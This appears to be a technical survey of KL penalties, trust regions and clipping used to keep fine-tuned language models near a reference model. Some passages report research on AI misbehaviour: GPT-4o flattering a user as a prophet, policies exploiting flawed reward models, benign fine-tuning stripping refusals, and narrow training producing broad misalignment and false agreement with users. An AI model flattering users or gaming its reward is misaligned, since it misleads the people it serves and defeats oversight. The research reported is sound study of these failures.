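# Position-weighted divergence constraints for keeping fine-tuned models close to a reference

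## Why fine-tuned models are kept close to a reference, and how the distance is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, or to adapt an assistant to a new job. A divergence constraint is a penalty or threshold that limits how far this training may move the model's predictions from those of an earlier version, called the reference model. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the checkpoint from which fine-tuning began. Most constraints apply equally to every token (a word or word fragment) in a response. Some newer ones are tighter at certain positions, usually the opening tokens. Whether that is an improvement depends on the constraint's purpose and on how researchers measure the distance.

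### How a model writes, and what training changes

A language model writes a response one token at a time. At each step it takes in the prompt and everything written so far, together called the prefix, and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until the draw produces an end marker. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these training methods, sets out. With x for the prompt, y for the response and hₜ for the prefix before token t,

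π(y | x) = π(y₁ | h₁) × π(y₂ | h₂) × … × π(yₙ | hₙ).

The letter π stands for the policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here, each action is the choice of the next token. Once drawn, a token stays in the prefix, so it affects the choice of all later tokens but no earlier ones.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given responses. The trainer feeds in a written answer and, at every position, raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model write its own responses and scores them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, put the two losses side by side:

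SFT: −E[log π(y | x)], with y from an outside source

Reinforcement learning: −E[A(x, y) log π(y | x)], with y from the model itself

The factor A, the advantage, is the score of a response relative to other responses to the same prompt. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The score may come from a reward model, a second network that predicts human preferences, or from a check such as comparing an answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

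### Three reasons to stay close

Every update changes weights the model also uses for other prompts, and the reward only approximates what the developers want. A policy trained without a constraint can therefore learn to produce responses that score well but serve users badly. Lambert cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model flattered users so heavily that it affirmed one user's sense of being both a god and a prophet. Preference data that overrates supportive answers can reinforce such behaviour.

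Fine-tuning can also erase old abilities. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to navigate city streets using absolute directions such as north and east. SFT on this task cut the model's per-step accuracy with left and right directions from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. The amount of forgetting therefore depends heavily on the training method.

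The remaining reason to keep a model close to its reference is that fine-tuning can make it lose safety behaviour, even when the training data are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary examples from the instruction dataset Alpaca. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

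In the same experiment, refusals collapsed almost at once, while general knowledge declined more slowly. The ASR was 71.2% after 5,000 examples, slightly lower than after 100. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guo and colleagues also found that ten safety examples were enough to bring the ASR back to zero after the 100-example training. A constraint that protects refusals may therefore do little to preserve general knowledge, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

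### The distance between two next-token distributions

Constraints of the kind discussed here compare the fine-tuned model's predictions with the reference's, rather than comparing their weights, because weight change is a poor guide to behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on a digit-recognition task and measured how much it forgot of a task it had learned earlier. Measures of weight change accounted for between 34% and 58% of the variance in forgetting, while the best measure of change in the output distribution accounted for 96%.

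Let P be the reference model's distribution over the next token and Q the fine-tuned model's, both after the same prefix. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected log-ratio of the two:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) ln( P(v) / Q(v) ), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm. It is zero when P and Q are identical, has no upper limit, and changes when P and Q are swapped. Forward KL puts the reference first and is large when the fine-tuned model gives little probability to tokens that the reference favours. Reverse KL, the usual penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, puts the fine-tuned model first. Lambert explains that it grows large when the fine-tuned model puts substantial probability where the reference puts little.

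Total variation (TV) is half the summed absolute difference, ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any set of tokens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of KL(P ‖ M) and KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2 is the midpoint distribution. It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

An example with a vocabulary of two tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure", shows how these measures differ. In case A, the reference assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model assigns them 0.5 each. Forward KL is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. In case B, the reference puts nearly all its probability on "Sorry", with 0.999 and 0.001, and the fine-tuned model assigns 0.9 and 0.1.

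| Measure | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (reference first) | 0.368 nats | 0.100 nats |
| Reverse KL (fine-tuned model first) | 0.511 nats | 0.367 nats |
| Total variation | 0.400 | 0.099 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.102 nats | 0.033 nats |

Total variation is three quarters lower in case B than in case A, but reverse KL is only a little more than a quarter lower. Nearly all of the reverse KL in case B comes from "Sure", which had almost no probability under the reference and became a hundred times more likely. A limit on KL divergence and a limit on total variation therefore permit different changes, even when they look equally strict on a typical token. By Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation, but a small total variation can occur with a very large KL divergence.

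### From one token to a whole response

Everything so far concerns a single prefix. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, define the divergence over whole strings, so that the sum runs over every response the model could write. There are infinitely many of these, and nobody can compute the sum exactly for a neural language model. The chain rule makes it manageable. Because the probability of a response is a product, the log-ratio of two such probabilities is a sum of log-ratios, one per token. Averaging each of those over the possible next tokens gives the token-level KL at that prefix, and what remains is an average over prefixes. With π₀ for the reference model,

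KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ Σₜ KL( π(· | hₜ) ‖ π₀(· | hₜ) ) ], with the prefixes hₜ sampled from π.

The sequence-level KL is thus the sum of the token-level KLs, each averaged over the prefixes that the fine-tuned model itself produces. (For forward KL, the prefixes come from the reference.)

In practice, one estimates the reverse KL by sampling some responses and averaging. The simplest estimator adds up the log-ratios of the sampled tokens, and it can give a negative number even though the true KL is never negative. In case A, drawing "Sorry" contributes ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 and drawing "Sure" contributes +1.61, while the true reverse KL is 0.51. Amini and colleagues replace each sampled log-ratio with the exact token-level KL at that prefix. The resulting estimate is still correct on average, is never negative, and has a variance no greater than that of the simplest estimator.

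Measuring on fixed training text gives a different quantity. Suppose that responses are two tokens long and the first token is as in case A. On the second token, the two models agree completely after "Sorry" and differ by 1 nat after "Sure". The fine-tuned model writes "Sure" half the time, so the sequence-level KL is 0.51 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.01 nats. The same two models score only 0.51 nats on a dataset in which every response begins with "Sorry", because the 1-nat difference after "Sure" is never measured. They score 1.51 nats on a dataset in which every response begins with "Sure". The figure from fixed text can therefore be too low or too high, and we can't determine which from the figure alone.

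This matters most for SFT, where the training responses are already available and a constraint that uses them requires no extra sampling. Such a constraint keeps the model close to the reference on those responses, but doesn't measure how far it diverges on responses it generates itself.

How well these measures predict harm is less settled than the digit experiment suggests. In that experiment, forward KL accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting, reverse KL for 93% and total variation for 80%. Shenfeld and colleagues report 71% for KL in their language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and the loss on other tasks, across its models, methods and datasets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured KL per token on the training data. More divergence went with more forgetting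 on one dataset, but often with less forgetting on a biomedical one. That comparison rests on six runs per combination of model and task, too few to overturn the general pattern. Still, total divergence seems to be only a rough gauge of forgetting, perhaps partly because it doesn't capture where in the sequence the divergence occurs.

### Two anchors

Reinforcement learning adds a second model that the trained model should stay close to, for a different reason. Generating responses is slow, so trainers produce them in batches. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. A frozen copy of the current model, called the rollout policy, generates a batch of responses. The trainer reuses that batch for several gradient steps, which move the trained policy away from the frozen copy. A new copy then replaces the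 old one, and the cycle repeats.

The further the policy moves within a cycle, the less the old responses resemble what it would write now, and the less reliable the updates become. A trust region limits this movement. Clipping, the common version, measures it using only the probability of the sampled token. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the total variation between the rollout policy and the trained one, either as a maximum over all prefixes or as a sum along responses that the rollout policy wrote. Neither measure involves the reference model.

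Lambert calls the combination of the two limits double regularization and points out that they can act separately. When a trainer takes only one gradient step per batch, the trained policy is still identical to the rollout policy at that step, so clipping never takes effect and only the penalty towards the reference restrains the model. The DAPO algorithm takes 16 steps per batch, while the open Tülu 3 recipe used 4 for its smaller models and 1 for its largest, to keep training stable.

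The opposite case is more important for safety. Because the rollout policy is updated during training, a run can stay within its trust region in every cycle and still end far from where it started. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that the implicit penalty in PPO, the best-known algorithm that uses clipping, is relative to a recent policy and only indirectly affects the distance from the initial one. Evidence that a trust region stabilises training is therefore not evidence that it preserves refusals.

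*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) replaces the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's own past weights. Together with a new way of estimating KL, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%. However, it protects the starting model's behaviour less than a fixed reference does, because the reference slowly follows the policy.

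With either anchor, a developer has to decide how much divergence to allow at each token, and whether a nat of divergence should count the same at token 3 as at token 3,000. The chain rule adds token-level divergences with equal weight, and most constraints follow it. Mao and colleagues object that an early change alters the context of everything after it. The finding known as shallow safety alignment, that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a response, also suggests constraining early tokens more tightly. But the chain rule already counts the later disagreement that an early change causes, and some responses depend on a very late token.

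## KL penalties that weight every token equally

The usual way to keep a policy near its reference during reinforcement learning is to subtract a price for distance from the reward. With r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x)), with y sampled from π.

The coefficient β is the penalty for each nat of KL divergence, so moving further from the reference improves the objective only if each extra nat raises the expected reward by more than β. This penalty is the same at every position in the response.

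### The policy the penalty aims for

This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, moving the reward inside the logarithm turns it into

−β E[ ln( π(y | x) / ( π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ].

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to one. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), makes it one:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective then equals β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when the divergence is zero. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference distribution with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

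Two responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, and a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). If the reference solves a problem 20% of the time, the optimal policy solves it 40% of the time at β = 1, 87.5% at β = 0.3 and 99.98% at β = 0.1. If the reference solves it only 0.1% of the time, the same values of β give 0.3%, 2.7% and 96%. A penalty that has little effect on easy problems can therefore prevent learning on hard ones.

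Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran this derivation backwards. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x), so any policy implies a reward function under which it would be optimal. They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another is σ(r₁ − r₂), the logistic function of the difference in reward. The term with Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels. With y₊ for the preferred response and y₋ for the rejected one, the loss is

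−E[ ln σ( β ln( π(y₊ | x)/π₀(y₊ | x) ) − β ln( π(y₋ | x)/π₀(y₋ | x) ) ) ].

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model and no sampling during training. Each log-ratio in its loss is a sum over tokens with equal weights, though some later variants use unequal weights.

DPO constrains the model less than its derivation suggests. Its loss has no term that measures divergence on responses the model generates, and β only scales the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. To represent a 90% preference, the log-ratios must differ by (ln 9)/β, or about 22 nats at β = 0.1. If the data contain only unanimous preferences, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β. Because the loss depends only on this gap, both responses can also become less likely while probability moves to text that no annotator has seen.

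### Estimating the penalty from sampled tokens

In reinforcement learning, the trainer usually computes the penalty from the tokens the policy samples. Let w be the reference's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. Three common estimators are K1, K2 and K3. The table applies them to case A above, in which the reference gives "Sorry" and "Sure" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the policy gives them 0.5 each. The last column shows how strongly each estimator pulls the policy back towards "Sorry" when the software differentiates it directly (the rate at which the average loss falls as the log-odds of "Sorry" rise).

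| Estimator | Value if "Sorry" is drawn | Value if "Sure" is drawn | Average value | Average pull towards "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1: −ln w | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 | 0 |
| K2: (ln w)²/2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 | 0.549 |
| K3: w − 1 − ln w | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 | 0.400 |
| Exact reverse KL | – | – | 0.511 | 0.549 |

K1 has the correct average value, but its gradient averages zero. K2 has the correct average gradient, although its average value is wrong. K3 is never negative and has the correct average value, but its average gradient of 0.400 is that of the forward KL. Zhang and Ba prove that these results hold for any vocabulary. They occur because differentiating a sampled value ignores the policy's effect on which token is drawn.

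A trainer can also subtract the estimate from the reward. The policy-gradient formula then accounts for the sampling, and K1 gives the correct gradient. Early reinforcement learning from human feedback worked this way. GRPO, now very common, samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores each relative to the group's average and puts K3 in the loss. Its objective, as written out in *iGRPO* (Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2026), averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. Tokens within a response therefore have equal weight, but a token in a 100-token response has ten times the weight of one in a 1,000-token response, for both the reward and the penalty.

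Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with β between 0.05 and 1 and responses of up to 1,024 tokens. K1 in the loss made several runs unstable, probably because it adds noise without, on average, pulling the policy toward the reference. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. The formulas suggest that this happens because the penalty's gradient can point the wrong way. For a single token, it equals the gradient of the reverse KL minus that of the forward KL. If the policy in case A has already cut the probability of "Sorry" to 0.1, this penalty lowers it further.

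The other two combinations, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, trained stably, and K1 in the reward scored higher. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. With both, lower values of β gave higher scores, as expected from the formula for the optimum.

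### Whether a token's gradient includes later divergence

K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss differ in more than the direction of the KL. Let ρₜ be the log-ratio ln( π(yₜ | hₜ)/π₀(yₜ | hₜ) ) of the drawn token, and let ωₜ be the gradient of ln π(yₜ | hₜ), which is the direction in weight space that makes this token more likely. The gradient of the sequence-level KL is the expected product of two sums, (ρ₁ + … + ρₙ)(ω₁ + … + ωₙ). Multiplying out gives a term for every pair of positions. Zhang and Ba show that the terms pairing a token with an *earlier* log-ratio vanish, because that log-ratio is already fixed when the token is drawn and ωₜ averages to zero after any prefix. This leaves

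sequence-level gradient: E[ Σₜ (ρₜ + ρₜ₊₁ + … + ρₙ) ωₜ ]

token-level gradient: E[ Σₜ ρₜ ωₜ ].

The second line comes from treating each prefix as fixed and differentiating only the divergence at that position. At the token level, a token's gradient therefore includes only its own divergence, whereas at the sequence level it also includes the divergence of every later token.

In the two-token example from the previous section, the models' distributions for the second token are identical after "Sorry" and differ by 1 nat after "Sure". The token-level gradient pulls the first choice towards "Sorry" with a strength of 0.55, ignoring the second token. The sequence-level gradient adds 0.25, for a total of 0.80, because choosing "Sure" leads to a prefix where the distributions differ.

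One argument for weighting by position is that uniform constraints ignore the downstream effects of an early change. This is true of a GRPO-style penalty but not of K1 in the reward, which has the same coefficient at every token and still penalizes an early token more heavily if much divergence follows from it.

The sequence-level version is noisy because the gradient of the first token contains a sum of thousands of random log-ratios. Zhang and Ba argue that for long reasoning with reliable rewards, trainers should put a token-level KL in the loss. In their test, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, which uses a sequence-level KL and a moving-average reference, reached an average accuracy of 10.6% on seven datasets. GRPO reached 31.2%, and GRPO with a moving-average reference reached 34.8%. But WARP is a different algorithm from GRPO, so the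 gap cannot be attributed to the KL term alone.

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the sequence-level option did better. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including later tokens either, because moving from K3 in the loss to K1 in the reward also replaces the forward KL with the reverse KL. The runs described above also used coefficients at least 50 times Zhang and Ba's 0.001, and the responses were short enough to keep the noise moderate. These differences probably don't fully explain the conflicting results, because K1 in the reward also scored higher in a separate set of runs with a coefficient of 0.005 and responses of up to 4,096 tokens. A fair test would keep the KL direction and the coefficient fixed and vary only whether the gradient includes later tokens.

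Estimating the KL more accurately may matter more than either choice. Zhang and Ba also computed the KL exactly over the 32 most probable tokens and used sampling only for the rest. With the forward KL, this raised the search average from 34.8% to 42.3%. With the reverse KL, the average reached only 36.4%, but adding a term that moves probability towards less likely tokens raised it to 42.5%.

### What the penalty achieves against over-optimisation

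The classic evidence on over-optimisation is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score under reinforcement learning followed d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depended on the size of the proxy.

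Adding a KL penalty did not improve this curve. For a given divergence, the penalised policy had a higher proxy score but no measurably higher gold score. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as early stopping would. The researchers warned that the result might depend on their settings, but it suggests that a uniform penalty limits how much a policy changes and does little to make those changes better.

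Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, raised a more basic objection. They proved that if errors in the reward have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows, then a policy can obtain arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no more useful than the reference. Suppose the reference writes some worthless text once in ten million responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores this text at 10,000. A policy that writes it once in a thousand responses gains about 10 points of expected reward. The divergence is only about 0.008 nats, because 999 responses in 1,000 are unchanged.

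The same researchers then examined open reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails, so the theorem describes a possible failure that they did not observe. Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed a modified DPO that adds the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio and so penalizes such rare, extreme changes heavily. The failure can't occur when rewards can only be 0 or 1, because the gain in expected reward can't exceed the total variation between the two policies, which Pinsker's inequality limits to √(KL/2).

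### Forgetting and misalignment from narrow training

Shenfeld and colleagues reported a strong link between forgetting and KL on the new task, which is often cited in favour of KL penalties. But their reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty, so the experiments test KL only as a predictor of forgetting. The researchers attribute the low divergence of these runs to the source of the training data. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers stayed about as close to the starting model as GRPO did, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers drifted like SFT.

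For an idealised family of policies and pass/fail rewards, reinforcement learning without a penalty provably converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. The penalised optimum π* approaches the same policy as the penalty weight β approaches zero. Real networks don't meet the proof's conditions, but the result helps to explain why removing the penalty often does little damage.

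The experiment that came closest to a causal test used the small digit network. Of all the fully correct labellings, they chose the one closest in KL to the starting model and ran SFT on it. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Lowering the divergence did reduce forgetting here, but they lowered it by choosing the training targets rather than by adding a KL penalty.

In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues directly tested a KL penalty against misalignment caused by narrow training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which makes a model give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects too. They then compared seven methods for confining the bad behaviour to medicine, using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. One method was a KL penalty towards the original model, computed on those examples and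 not on the medical data.

Mixing the examples into the training data did not improve general alignment. Giving them more weight did, but the model learned the medical task less well. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of general alignment and medical performance, although a trade-off remained. The article reports that a separate team using the same medical data also found a KL penalty more effective than mixing. One likely reason is that a KL penalty gives a target probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, whereas ordinary training on the same text gives only one correct token.

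In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user was always right, and the model learned to agree with users who were wrong. The KL penalty and a penalty on changes in internal representations both helped. Removing the part of each update that conflicted with the alignment data did best, but results varied too much across six training runs for a firm ranking. The choice of alignment data had a clear effect, since only examples about greatest common divisors prevented false agreement on such problems. A uniform penalty on a few hundred well-chosen prompts can thus protect behaviour, and the choice of prompts may matter as much as the weighting of their tokens.

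### Which recipes still use a penalty

Reinforcement-learning recipes published since 2025 differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1 (2025) with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift within each 400-step stretch rather than over the whole run. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) also kept the penalty and periodically reset the reference.

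Yu, Zhang and colleagues dropped the KL penalty from DAPO (2025), arguing that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Mistral AI gave a similar reason for dropping it in *Magistral* (2025) and added that keeping a copy of the reference model was not worth the computation. The Allen Institute for AI also removed it for *Olmo 3* (2025) and reported no over-optimisation or instability. DeepSeek-AI kept the penalty in DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), but corrected the bias in K3 and varied the penalty's strength by domain. It found that mathematics did best with a weak penalty or none.

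Among work from 2026, *iGRPO* keeps the KL penalty in its objective. Zhang and Ba use a coefficient of 0.001, and found that some penalty was necessary to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty also stabilised asynchronous training, in which the responses come from copies of the model that are several updates old. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, each with a coefficient of 0.005, both stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty. They note that regularly resetting the reference can close the gap between training with and without a penalty.

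In these cases the penalty towards the reference mainly keeps training stable. At a coefficient of 0.001, one nat of divergence subtracts only a thousandth of the reward for a correct answer, which is too little to hold a policy near its starting point if moving away from it raises the reward. The recipes that dropped the penalty were mostly for tasks with checkable answers, where over-optimisation is less of a threat, and were evaluated largely by benchmark scores. Their success shows that a model can learn mathematics without a penalty, but it is poor evidence about whether the model still refuses harmful requests afterwards.

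### Long passages and single-token decisions

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, argue that a KL penalty with equal token weights constrains some parts of a response more than others. They divide a reasoning model's response into long passages that work towards an answer and short decisions about whether to stop or try again. A passage of several hundred tokens adds several hundred terms to the KL sum, while a decision adds one. They conclude that the penalty keeps the passages close to the reference and leaves the decisions relatively free to change. In their view, this helps explain why reinforcement learning teaches models to correct themselves.

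A passage has a larger total KL penalty than a single decision token because it contains more tokens, but every token is penalized at the same rate per nat of divergence. With a token-level gradient, the pull on the decision token depends only on that token's own divergence, so longer neighbouring passages do not weaken it.

Zhao and colleagues analyse the sequence-level gradient. Their equations add the expected penalty of the next passage to the decision to try again. Only the final decision to stop has no such penalty added, because no passage follows it. If the model's later attempts diverge a lot from the reference, the penalty discourages trying again.

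The paper's numerical example contains an error that produces most of the effect. In the example, a model answers 7 × 8 incorrectly, tries again, answers correctly and stops. Each answer is eight tokens long, and the example multiplies the log-ratio of the *whole answer* by eight. That log-ratio is already the sum over the eight tokens, because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. With the extra factor, the penalty's gradient is 0.186 for the answering parameter and 0.079 for the parameter that governs trying again. Without it, the gradients are about 0.003 and 0.021, so the penalty acts more strongly on the decision to try again. One short trajectory is weak evidence either way, but the corrected example does not support the claim.

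The experiment does not test the claim either. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers and tested it on other sizes. On three-digit by six-digit problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 90% and the one trained by SFT on examples of self-correction scored 49%. On three-digit by nine-digit problems, the scores were 34% and 0%. The reinforcement learning model still rejected 40% to 60% of its wrong answers on the harder problems, while the SFT model rejected almost none. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model when to try again. But the reinforcement learning run used a KL term in the loss, with a coefficient of 0.001, whereas the theory concerns a KL term in the reward, and no run varied the coefficient to test whether the penalty affected the results.

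A narrower version of the argument still holds. In case B of the previous section, the probability of "Sure" rises from 0.1% to 10%, which gives a reverse KL of 0.37 nats. If that token opens a 500-token response and nothing else changes, the average divergence is less than 0.001 nats per token. A slight change of style that adds 0.001 nats at every token would total 0.5 nats. A uniform penalty would therefore penalize the style change more, even if it alters only the wording while the change to "Sure" turns refusals into harmful answers.

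## Trust regions with one threshold for every token

The KL penalties described so far keep a policy near a reference that is fixed or changes slowly. A trust region instead keeps it near the rollout policy while the trainer reuses a batch of responses. Those responses become more stale (out of date) with every update.

### Why stale responses mislead the trainer

Let μ be the rollout policy and π the policy being trained. The ratio qₜ = π(yₜ | hₜ)/μ(yₜ | hₜ) measures how much a token's probability has changed since it was sampled from μ. Multiplying a response's reward by the product of all its ratios would correct exactly for sampling from the older policy. But over 1,000 tokens, ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000 and ratios of 0.99 to about 0.00004, so a few responses would dominate every update.

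Trainers therefore replace the product with a sum. With A for the advantage, they maximise the surrogate objective

E[ Σₜ qₜ A ], with responses sampled from μ.

The surrogate's gradient is correct when π and μ are identical, but the surrogate treats each token's change separately and becomes unreliable as the two policies move apart. Suppose a response consists of two tokens, each "heads" or "tails", and earns a reward of 1 if exactly one is "heads". The rollout policy writes "heads" half the time at each position, so it succeeds 50% of the time. Raising the probability of "heads" to 0.8 at both positions cuts the success rate to 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. The surrogate predicts no change, because in each rewarded response one token becomes 60% more likely and the other 60% less likely, and these changes cancel.

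Even without reuse, a mismatch arises because the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A rounding difference can change which sub-networks are used, and a token with a probability of 0.9 in one program can then have a probability of 0.001 in the other.

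### TRPO's explicit limit

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that the surrogate's error grows at most with the square of the largest total variation between the two policies. Their formula discounts later rewards, which language-model training usually doesn't do. Qi, Zhou and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version for responses of up to T tokens and rewards no larger than ξ:

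true improvement ≥ predicted improvement − 2ξT(T − 1)D².

Here D is the largest token-level total variation after any prefix. In the coin example, T is 2, ξ is 1 and D is 0.3, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.36, twice the actual error of 0.18. If the predicted improvement exceeds the error term, the update is certain to help. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which aims to unify current algorithms in terms of divergence, starts from the same kind of bound.

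Following the bound exactly would permit only tiny steps, and nobody can check every prefix. TRPO therefore maximises the surrogate subject to a limit δ on the *average* KL divergence from the old policy. With δ = 0.01, simulated robots trained with TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk. A similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient failed to produce hopping or walking gaits that moved forward. However, an average of 0.01 nats allows a divergence of 10 nats at one prefix in a thousand. TRPO also needs the curvature of the KL divergence at every update, which takes a lot of computation for a model with billions of weights.

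### How PPO and GRPO clip

PPO replaces the explicit limit with a rule that looks only at the sampled token. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced each term of the surrogate with

min( qₜ A, clip(qₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where the clip function moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end. With ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Once the clipped term is the smaller one, changing the token's probability no longer changes the objective, so the token contributes no gradient.

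| Advantage | Ratio | Direction of the update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1.2 | Raises the probability further | Dropped |
| Positive | Below 1.2 | Raises the probability | Kept |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | Lowers the probability further | Dropped |
| Negative | Above 0.8 | Lowers the probability | Kept |

PPO keeps every update that moves a token back towards its rollout probability. For example, a token whose ratio has fallen to 0.5 still gets its full update if its advantage is positive. But when clipping drops a token's update, it doesn't pull the probability back, and updates for other tokens change the same weights, so the token's ratio can drift further out of range.

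Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and training with no limit averaged −0.39. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units and output continuous movements, which is a very different problem from selecting one of 100,000 or more tokens.

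GRPO changes how the trainer computes the advantage but keeps the clipping. Many recipes now raise the upper limit on the probability ratio to about 1.28, a change known as clip-higher, so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can increase more.

### A rare token and a common one

The ratio is a poor measure of how much the whole distribution has changed. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with a rare token that has a positive advantage and has become more likely, and a common token that has a negative advantage and has become less likely. For each token, the divergences below treat all other tokens as a single alternative.

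| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the rollout policy | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Probability under the trained policy | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Total variation | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| KL divergence (rollout policy first) | 0.009 nats | 0.181 nats |
| PPO with ε = 0.2 | Drops the update | Keeps the update |
| Total-variation limit of 0.15 | Keeps the update | Drops the update |

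With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 for the probability ratio, PPO lets a token with probability 0.0001 rise only to 0.00012 before clipping takes effect, but lets a token with probability 0.99 fall to 0.792. The permitted shift is almost 10,000 times larger for the common token. PPO therefore blocks an increase of about 1 percentage point in the rare token's probability but permits a decrease of 19 percentage points in the common token's.

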